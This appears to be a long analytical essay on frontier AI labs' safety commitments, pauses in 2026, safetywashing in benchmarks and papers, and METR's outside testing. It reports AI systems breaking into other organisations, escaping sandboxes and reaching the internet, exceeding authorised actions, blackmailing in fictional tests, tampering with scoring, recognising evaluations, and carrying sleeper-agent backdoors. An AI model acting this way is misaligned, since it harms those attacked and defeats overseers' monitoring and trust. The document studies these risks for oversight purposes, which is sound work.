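The argument that some safeguards are impossible to build is better, since a promise nobody can keep will eventually fail. Anthropic points out that it could have defined the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, which would have attracted less criticism and been worse. But if nobody can build a safeguard, that is also a reason not to build the model that needs it, as the original promise implied. Anthropic now thinks that stopping alone would leave the world less safe. That may be true, but a company that only wanted to keep selling would reach the same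 conclusion.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made an exception to its safety requirements in case competitors were less careful. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what they are. But if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area.

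It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival and share information to show this. The clause still drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, as Fortune (2025) reported.

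The clause could let OpenAI's safeguards fall almost to the level of the least careful developer's. Suppose that, on an invented scale, OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards that rate 6. OpenAI may then lower its own to just above 6, and if a third company releases a similar model at 3, to just above 3. The condition about overall risk should limit the fall, but it gets easier to satisfy as rivals make the world more dangerous, because each further model then adds less risk.

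### Why a company that wants a pause may not pause alone

Both policies respond to the same incentive, which a simple game can illustrate. Companies A and B each decide whether to pause or continue. Each cell shows how good the outcome is for A, then for B.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. So A does better by continuing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone doesn't solve it, because even if A were certain that B would pause, A would still gain by continuing.

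A conditional promise can help. Suppose each company pauses for as long as the other does and resumes if it catches the other cheating. A company that secretly continues gets 4 if nobody notices and 1 if the other finds out and resumes. If the chance of getting caught is *q*, cheating is worth 4 − 3*q* on average and an honest pause is worth 3, so pausing is the better choice when *q* is above one third. False alarms raise that threshold. If an honest company faces a one in four risk that its rival wrongly accuses it and resumes, an honest pause is worth only 2.5 on average, and *q* has to be above one half.

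This is why a conditional promise needs verification. Anthropic's remaining duties to delay depend on "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether those duties apply. OpenAI can't rigorously confirm that a rival's safeguards are weak without knowing what they are. Such promises can work only if somebody can see whether a company's chips are training a new model and how its safeguards perform in tests. Otherwise, the companies can sincerely hold these policies and still never pause.

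The game leaves out repeated rounds, in which a company that cheats today can lose its rival's cooperation for years. With these payoffs, cheating gains one point now and loses two in every later round, so a company should keep to the pause if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. That reasoning fails if the company thinks the next model might give it a permanent lead. There are also more than two companies, and one that refuses to join may be enough to end a joint pause.

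Public pressure changes the payoffs. If continuing alone would anger customers and legislators enough to cut the payoff from 4 to 2.5, a company would rather pause when its rival pauses. It would still continue if it expected the rival to continue, so each would need some assurance that the other would pause.

The companies may also disagree about the danger. One that thinks the risk is small might value a joint pause at less than 1, and then no agreement would suit both. One that is terrified might still continue if it thinks stopping alone would barely reduce the risk, because the other would build the same thing a few months later. That is roughly Anthropic's position, and it means a company's refusal to pause unilaterally doesn't show that its leaders disbelieve their own warnings.

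### What the companies stopped in 2026

Two companies paused alone in 2026, briefly and only in part, although on a strict reading of the game none should have.

| When | Company | What it stopped | How long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | No start date given | The break-in, and concern about Astra's hacking ability |
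| Reported 31 August | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations, and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Breaches during misconfigured tests |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Frontier training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | A research model reached the internet |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | Poor results in internal tests |

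OpenAI's first pause followed the discovery that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the pause on 18 August, after training had partly resumed. The pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and extend its monitoring. Other research and work on customer products continued, as Fortune (2026) noted.

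A second concern was Astra, a forthcoming model. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The framework actually calls for a halt at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. By 18 August, some Astra training was running under the strictest controls while much of the rest stayed paused. OpenAI could fairly answer that it hadn't yet confirmed the level, or that the new controls were the required safeguards, but no outsider could check. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experiments. According to AFP, it began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

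Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), published on 19 August, reported that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It had revealed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Its pause was narrower than OpenAI's, so the two statements don't strictly conflict, but anyone who read only the first would have got the wrong impression.

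OpenAI's September pause was broader and has ended. It began after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws. It said the agents had found no easy way out that would also have evaded its monitors.

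The restart became public only on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. For three weeks, a rival that had promised to pause for as long as OpenAI did could not have known from public information that the pause was over.

The shelved release was different because the product was finished or nearly finished. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, wrote on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

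### How much the pauses reveal about motives

The August pause cost OpenAI something, though the company published no total. It wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that the new monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the break-in investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but that is a separate expense and a small one for a company of this size. The monitoring may be the better signal, because OpenAI will have to keep paying for it after the news coverage stops.

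OpenAI has described the pause as acting on its commitment to slow or stop unsafe development. A company that cared only about its image would also have had good reasons to pause. OpenAI's agents had just attacked another business, and a repeat could have brought lawsuits and driven away customers. Politicians were also paying attention. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes lawmakers stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra. This resembles the earlier example of a costly act under outside pressure, where the observer's confidence rose only from 50% to 60%.

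Much the same goes for September. Stopping frontier training for 11 days is expensive, and the flaws OpenAI found suggest it used the time for real repairs. But it had just lost control of a model for the second time in three months, and carrying on would have been hard to defend. Anthropic's pause also followed incidents, and its halt to external cyber evaluations is ambiguous for another reason. The halt reduces the chance of another accident, but it also temporarily removes one of the ways people outside the company learn what its models can do.

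The shelved release is the best evidence of restraint. Nothing in the reports suggests that GPT-6.1 Astra had harmed anyone outside the company, and OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of its own tests. This shows that internal testing can stop a product, which some critics doubt. The decision could also have been commercial, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and it came during the September pause, when a release would have looked reckless. If 60% of committed companies and 30% of image-driven ones would have shelved the model, an observer who started at even odds would then be about 67% confident that OpenAI was committed. These percentages are invented, so the exact figure means little, but the shelving should count for more than the pauses and less than an equally expensive decision made in a quiet year.

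### The calls for a joint slowdown

By late August the companies had settled on "pacing", a milder word than "pause". Axios reported that all the frontier developers had adopted the term and signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, but that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing.

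Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. President Trump, whose government could in principle enforce a joint pause on American companies, said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press.

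A call for a joint slowdown is weak evidence of a company's motives. In the game, both companies prefer the joint pause whether they care about safety or only about their own payoff, and a company that is ahead might especially want everyone to stop where they are. The company making the call gives up nothing until others accept. Amodei did commit Anthropic to one of his three steps, admitting outside evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. That is much less than a pause, but a conditional promise to pause can't work unless somebody outside the company can see whether it has stopped.

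## Measuring whether published safety research is about safety

Outsiders can read the safety research a company publishes but can see little of its computing budget or training runs, so they rely heavily on its papers to judge whether it takes safety seriously. But a paper can have "safety" in its title and do little to reduce risk, and researchers have tried several ways to measure how often that happens.

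### What people mean by safetywashing

The word "safetywashing" is modeled on "greenwashing", the practice of making a company look kinder to the environment than it is. Scholl (2022) proposed it for AI in *Safetywashing*, although a reader replied that people in AI ethics were already using it in 2018. His first example of greenwashing was the oil company Chevron, which owns a two-acre butterfly reserve in California and reportedly spends little on maintaining it and many millions on advertising it. Another was the hotel signs that encourage guests to reuse their towels. He guessed that the signs do a little good and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care, so greenwashing can be both useful and well meant.

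*Beware safety-washing*, a forum post from January 2023, defines the term as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when it isn't. One tactic it lists is growing a safety team and showing it to the media without giving it much power, which is close to what members of OpenAI's Superalignment team later described. The post also warns that companies have less reason to do safety work if they can get credit without doing it. One reader objected that a company's carbon emissions can at least be measured, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so people could use the term to attack anyone who prefers a different approach.

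People also disagree about whether safetywashing has to be deliberate. Some safety researchers take the term as an accusation of lying, and reply that they know the people involved and believe they are sincere. Critics often mean that pay, prestige and the employer's interests make researchers more prone to mistakes that suit the company, usually without their noticing. A statistician at a tobacco company, for example, may honestly believe an analysis that errs in the company's favour. This criticism doesn't dispute researchers' sincerity, so vouching for it is no defence. But the criticism is hard to test, because a critic would have to show that a company's errors favour it more often than honest errors would.

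### A test that ignores motives

In *Safetywashing*, a paper with the same title as Scholl's post, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) avoided the question of intent by examining benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. If a model's score on a safety benchmark mostly reflects how capable the model is, a company can raise the score by training a bigger model and then present the gain as progress on safety.

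They began with a table that had a row for each model and a column for each of twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They rescaled every column to have the same average and spread, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its numbers were larger. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. Models that do well on one capability benchmark tend to do well on the others, so this single sum captured 70.8% of the variance among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns them into assistants. They used each model's weighted sum as its capability score.

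For each safety benchmark, they then compared the models' ranking on that benchmark with their ranking by capability, using Spearman's correlation. For rankings without ties, this is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the gap between a model's two ranks. If five models are in the same order on both lists except that the top two are swapped, the squared gaps add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. The correlation ranges from 100% for identical rankings to −100% for opposite ones.

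| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability (chat models) |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
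| TAP | Resisting automated attempts to get round safeguards | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the SAT and the ACT, two American school tests of mathematics, have a correlation of 81.5%, and the capability benchmarks averaged 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. QuALITY, which had the highest correlation, is a reading test that counts as a safety benchmark because researchers have used it in experiments on supervising models whose work people can't easily check. The lowest correlation was almost bound to be negative, because models score higher on that benchmark the less they know about dangerous subjects, and better models know more about most subjects.

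Whether a benchmark measures safety can depend as much on its formula as on its subject. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, adds a term for miscalibration to a term that shrinks as the model gets more accurate. Lower scores are better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.24 because the second term is 0.6 × 0.4. A model that is right 90% of the time and always gives 95% confidence is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of about 0.09 (0.05² + 0.9 × 0.1). Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 20.1% between accuracy and a measure of calibration error alone. A company could therefore truthfully report a better Brier score for a new model that is less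 well calibrated than its predecessor.

### What later tests found

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, so its exact figures are out of date. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found a less consistent pattern. Safety benchmarks that shared a label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often ranked the models quite differently. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was negative, so more capable models did worse. The results held in separate analyses of models from before and after October 2024.

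The scoring method also mattered. Benchmarks on which another AI model graded free-form answers tended to rank models in a similar order, even when they were meant to measure different things. Some benchmarks passed, including a test of whether models refuse harmless requests, which fitted its own label much better than any capability label.

BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, is the best example of a mislabelled benchmark. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. They add that BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. Ren and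 colleagues had already complained that Google DeepMind reported a part of BBQ as a safety metric, although its creators had included that part only for comparison. This could happen without any deceit, because a team in a hurry is likely to choose a well-known benchmark.

Safety tests of AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, seem less tied to capability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models and compared the results with the models' scores on two knowledge tests. Knowledge scores correlated at +0.60 with success at ordinary tasks, but only +0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. They describe all their analyses as exploratory, and the samples of models were small. A trade-off between two of the benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared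 when the sample grew to eighteen.

A model can score well on some safety benchmarks without being safe. R-Judge asks a model to say whether records of agents' behaviour are unsafe, and 52.7% of them are. A model that labels every record unsafe catches all the unsafe ones, and 52.7% of its labels are correct. The official formula combines those two rates into a score of 0.69, which beat five of the 21 models that were telling the records apart. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on it but the second-lowest score of 18 models on a science test, so some of its apparent safety may be incompetence.

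Researchers disagree about which tests measure safety. Ren and colleagues examined GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, as a safety benchmark because its creators meant it for research on supervising advanced models. Wang and colleagues used the same questions to measure knowledge. Ren and colleagues also treated ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, as a measure of alignment. *PropensityBench* (2025) uses those ratings to measure general capability, and reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between them and its own safety score. A company could therefore present a high Arena rating as progress in either alignment or capability. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found technical and conceptual weaknesses well beyond the link with capability.

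### When a benchmark tracks capability and is still about safety

Ren and colleagues accept that a benchmark can measure a real safety property and still correlate strongly with capability. For example, a hospital might test how often a model recommends a lethal dose of a drug. More capable models would probably make this mistake less often, so the score would track capability, but patients would still be safer. Ren and colleagues argue that if a problem will shrink anyway as models improve, safety researchers should work on problems that won't. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a companion post, adds that such a benchmark may miss the cases where more capable models aren't safer.

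Correlations across models also can't show what a technique does. A researcher might apply a new method to one model and raise its TruthfulQA score by ten points without making it any better at mathematics or reading. That would be progress on truthfulness, even though the benchmark closely tracks capability across models. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers have tried to establish norms for such like-for-like comparisons before, and that later work drifted away from them. A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since one that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero.

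The correlation is therefore more useful for checking a company's claim than for condemning a whole research field. When a developer announces that its new model is more truthful than the last one, an outsider can ask how much of the improvement the extra capability would have produced by itself, and count only the rest as evidence of safety work.

### Counting the companies' papers

Benchmarks can't show which problems a company chooses to study, so Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They read through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers whose first author worked at one of the three, then assigned each paper to a single category. Their first version missed relevant papers because of a fault in their code, and they corrected the error.

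Of the 80 papers, 31 were about making better use of human feedback in training, 19 were about interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), 10 were about robustness to unusual inputs, and 9 were about testing for dangerous abilities. Only one was about building a model that deceives or misbehaves in order to study it. None were about the risks of AI systems interacting with each other, or about controlling a model that may be working against its developer.

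Delaney and colleagues then asked whether research on each topic would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Work on human feedback, for example, improves the product and makes chatbots less likely to insult people. Three topics had few or no papers, and the team didn't expect companies' incentives to work on them to grow much: deliberately misaligned models, interactions between AI systems, and new designs that are safe by construction, for instance because someone can prove how they will behave. They suggested that progress on these topics might be slow without support from governments, universities or donors.

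The most popular topic is thus also the one where safety is hardest to distinguish from product quality. The two human-preference benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined had correlations of 62% and 79% with capability. A company interested only in sales would have chosen much the same topic, but a company committed to safety might have too, since OpenAI's plan for superintelligence depended on finding better ways to supervise models. Short-term profit is a weaker explanation for interpretability research, which made up about a quarter of the papers. Delaney and colleagues note that this work is fairly unproblematic to publish, which could inflate its share. Some research on defending models against attack is safer to keep private, so the count probably understates how much of it companies do.

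Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, asked what happens after a model goes on sale. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, they classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. They then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-stakes uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, persuasion, misinformation and copyright, and found that only 4% of the corporate papers dealt with these.

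Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and limited access to data. A company that studies how its chatbot misleads customers may produce evidence for a lawsuit, while research on a model in the laboratory carries less of that risk. This can't fully explain why the universities' figure was only 6%, because universities don't sell chatbots. But the companies hold the records of how people use their products, and outside researchers mostly can't see them. If this lack of access is part of the explanation, the companies' incentives hold back academic research too, because the companies decide who gets the data.

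Neither count includes unpublished work, and Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, where companies report many of their tests on finished products. A short paper counts as much as a team's year-long project. Most importantly, the counts don't measure which safeguards a company uses. A company could publish ten good papers on detecting deception and never use the methods on the models it sells, or it could run an excellent monitoring system and write nothing about it.

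### Scorecards and the market for a good name

Most job candidates, customers and legislators won't read 80 papers, so they rely on summaries. Two outside scorecards have become well known. One is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which independent experts grade companies on public documents and answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies, including Meta and xAI, a D or slightly lower. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of systems more capable than people.

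Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index instead measures how much a company publicly discloses about its models. It awards up to 100 points for information on subjects such as training data, computing power and a model's effects on its users. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers changed the criteria. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. These scores don't measure how safe the companies' models are.

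Scorecards of this kind change what companies publish. The average score on Stanford's index rose by 21 points between 2023 and 2024, and much of the rise came from companies disclosing new information to the researchers during the grading. That is a success for a transparency index, which is meant to measure disclosure, but a problem for a safety index. Suppose a company has a month of staff time to either write a whistleblower policy or repair a monitoring system whose details it has to keep secret. The policy will probably raise its grade and the repair won't, even if the repair prevents more harm. A company that withholds details because of real security concerns can therefore score lower than one that publishes more.

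Documents also go out of date. Both scorecards appeared before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so any credit an expert gave the company for that promise in December 2025 was outdated within three months. Still, outsiders could notice the change only because Anthropic had written the promise down in detail. Grading documents at least gives companies a reason to publish commitments that outsiders can later hold them to.

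Companies probably gain more reputation by reaching a respectable score than by improving it to an excellent one. Stanford's researchers found that the leading frontier developers were in the middle of their ranking, and suggested that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to come first. If customers and recruits look only for warning signs, a company gains little from earning the last thirty points.

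### Publishing bad news about one's own models

Companies also publish findings that make for bad publicity. Hubinger's project on hidden goals, the subject of the 2023 meeting, led to the paper *Sleeper Agents* in January 2024. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, tested 16 models from different developers in fictional office scenarios. In one, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it, and Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs.

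Sceptics call it advertising when a company publishes alarming results about its own model. A model clever enough to blackmail somebody sounds powerful, and the company seems honest for disclosing it. Such results also attract journalists and support the case that the world needs careful companies like the one that published them.

In the blackmail scenario, Claude tied with a Google model for the worst rate. If the findings were mainly advertising, we would expect the company's own product to do better than its rivals'. We would also expect such papers to be common, since they would be good for business, but Delaney and colleagues found only one among the 80 and didn't expect incentives to produce many more. Companies have published more since, so either the incentives changed or Delaney and colleagues gave too little weight to what the researchers themselves wanted to study.

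The idea that bad behaviour advertises a powerful model also has mixed support. Wang and colleagues ran a version of the blackmail and leaking scenarios on 21 models and found a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and good behaviour, so the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. Across a wider panel of 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16, though the data were too thin to show that the relation had changed. One capable model, OpenAI's o3-mini, blackmailed or leaked in 1% of decisions, while Mistral Large did so in 85%. Models with similar knowledge scores also behaved differently depending on who had made them. A high blackmail rate therefore seems to reflect how a company trained its model at least as much as how capable the model is. It is also unlikely to attract businesses that want an agent to read their email.

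The advertising theory is more convincing as an explanation of which bad news companies publish. The blackmail was fictional and hurt nobody, so admitting it exposed Anthropic to little legal risk. Anyone who pays for access to the models can also run such scenarios, as Wang and colleagues did, and a company loses less by publishing a flaw that others would soon have found. Anthropic therefore risked less than the headlines suggest, which makes the publication weaker evidence of a sincere interest in safety. The research is no less useful for that, because other people could rerun the experiment and find out which models had the problem.

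A published finding is better evidence of candour when only the company could have made it. In OpenAI's work with Apollo Research on scheming, for example, the evidence that models sometimes recognised the tests came from their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI doesn't show customers that reasoning in full, so few outsiders could have noticed if it had left the finding out.

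## What outside testers could see and say: METR's work up to mid-2026

A developer's own staff can read a model's hidden reasoning whenever they like, but outside testers need permission. What the public learns from outside tests depends on what the developer shows the testers and what it lets them publish. METR, a non-profit that studies whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophes, has tested models for developers since 2023. Its reports often describe the terms on which it worked, so they are a good record of how testers' access and freedom to publish have changed.

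METR began as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in December 2023. It is best known for measuring a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluations up to September 2026, twelve of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, whose weights anyone can download, so METR didn't need the companies' permission.

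The first partnerships, on GPT-4 and an early Claude, gave METR very little power. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people not to describe this work as an audit. A non-disclosure agreement covered all of it, METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to affect a release. OpenAI didn't let the testers fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on their own examples). It also didn't give them the final version, which was more capable in some of the ways they were testing.

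### Why querying a model isn't enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access by what a tester can look at. With black-box access, testers send the model prompts and read its answers, much as a customer does. With white-box access, they can also examine the model's weights and its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), and they can fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, code, internal test results and help from the developer's staff. Many arrangements fall in between. For instance, a developer can let testers analyse a model's internals over a remote connection without letting them copy the weights.

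Casper and colleagues argue that querying alone can't support a rigorous audit, because no finite number of prompts can rule out a failure. If a model does something dangerous on one prompt in 10,000, a tester who tries 3,000 random prompts has a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 30,000 prompts the chance falls to 5%, but more prompts help much less if the failure has a specific trigger. For example, a tester who never mentioned the year 2024 could easily have missed the flaw in the *Sleeper Agents* models.

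A tester who can only send prompts also can't test the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, the tester can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer, which matters if someone later gets round the filter. Developers who know the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Access to the internals lets testers search for failures systematically, by calculating which small changes to a prompt would push the model towards a bad answer. Testers who can fine-tune the model can bring back harmful abilities that safety training only suppressed. The developer's documents show which risks its staff have already examined, so testers can spend their time on the others.

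*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum an informative audit needs. Testing a system's outputs gives direct evidence of how it behaves, works for any design, and carries less risk of a leak. Casper and colleagues would accept most of this, and they concede that methods for interpreting a model's internals are still imperfect. They differ over when an auditor needs more access. Three of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from better access, though that doesn't affect whether their technical points are correct.

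The case for deeper access has become stronger since 2024 because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports two experiments from Apollo's work with OpenAI on scheming that a tester who could only send prompts couldn't have run. When researchers edited o3's chain of thought to remove remarks about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

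Even the chain of thought doesn't always show that a model has recognised a test. Anthropic found signs of such recognition in Mythos Preview's activations in 6.5% of cases, but in its written reasoning in 0.8%. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to have access to at least the raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also argues that outside testers should have the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

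### Fifteen days with o3 and o4-mini

METR published its report on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. According to OpenAI, METR worked for 15 days on earlier checkpoints of the models and received some of the company's internal test results and help interpreting them. METR found that both models were more capable than any other public model. It also caught o3 trying to cheat in about 1% of its attempts at tasks. On one programming task, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs.

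METR thought it might have underestimated the models. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that the evaluation took place "in a relatively short time". METR had used only simple scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps), and it expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. A company could treat a low score as evidence of safety even if the score was low only because the testers ran out of time.

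Days earlier, the Financial Times had reported that test periods at OpenAI were shrinking. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, and OpenAI had done some of its most demanding tests, which involve fine-tuning a model on specialised data, only on older and weaker models. A former employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of the version that customers would use. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that one current tester called the shorter schedule "reckless".

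OpenAI answered that automation had made testing more efficient, that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Automation speeds up existing tests, but it helps less with working out how to get the best performance from an unfamiliar model, which METR felt it had too little time to do.

OpenAI's answers to a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute suggest that METR was among the outside testers with the longest access to o3 before release. OpenAI said the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had was more than two weeks, which fits METR's 15 days. Other testers could still have had less than a week, as the press reported. The most technical access OpenAI gave anyone was to a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. OpenAI did not select two other possible answers,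 fine-tuning without restrictions and access to the model's internals.

OpenAI also described its rules on publication. Evaluators could publish what they liked about their tests of the released model, but they needed approval to publish results from before the release. OpenAI had the final say over how its system cards described their work. Because OpenAI disclosed these rules, people could at least criticize them. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, reported giving evaluators longer access with fewer limits but declined to name them, so nobody could ask them to confirm this. xAI said it had commissioned no outside tests before release.

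### A review with one passage removed

Later in 2025, METR reviewed OpenAI's methods instead of testing a model. OpenAI was about to release gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone would be able to download, and had deliberately fine-tuned it for harmful uses to see how dangerous it could become. OpenAI argued that few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment and expertise for such experiments, so outsiders could contribute more by checking its methods than by repeating its work. That argument is reasonable, but under this arrangement the reviewers had to rely on experiments that OpenAI had designed and run.

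METR (2025) says that OpenAI set a deliberately narrow scope. Recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk and better ways of measuring it, and they had to be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days using data it could obtain. OpenAI did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. By METR's count, OpenAI fully adopted five of the six most urgent.

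The remaining urgent recommendation was that OpenAI state clearly which results would make it classify a model as High, the level at which its framework requires safeguards before release. OpenAI replied that it weighs several kinds of evidence together. When METR raised the point again, the company said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them, or how it had recorded them. METR could therefore check much of the experiment but not whether OpenAI had applied its own thresholds to the result.

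OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's account. It asked METR to remove a comparison between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version, because it considers unpublished drafts confidential. METR had used the comparison to discuss how OpenAI responded to the recommendation about thresholds, the one urgent point OpenAI had left partly unresolved. Many companies would object to outsiders quoting a draft, and METR says its conclusions stayed the same, but readers lost some of the evidence on that point.

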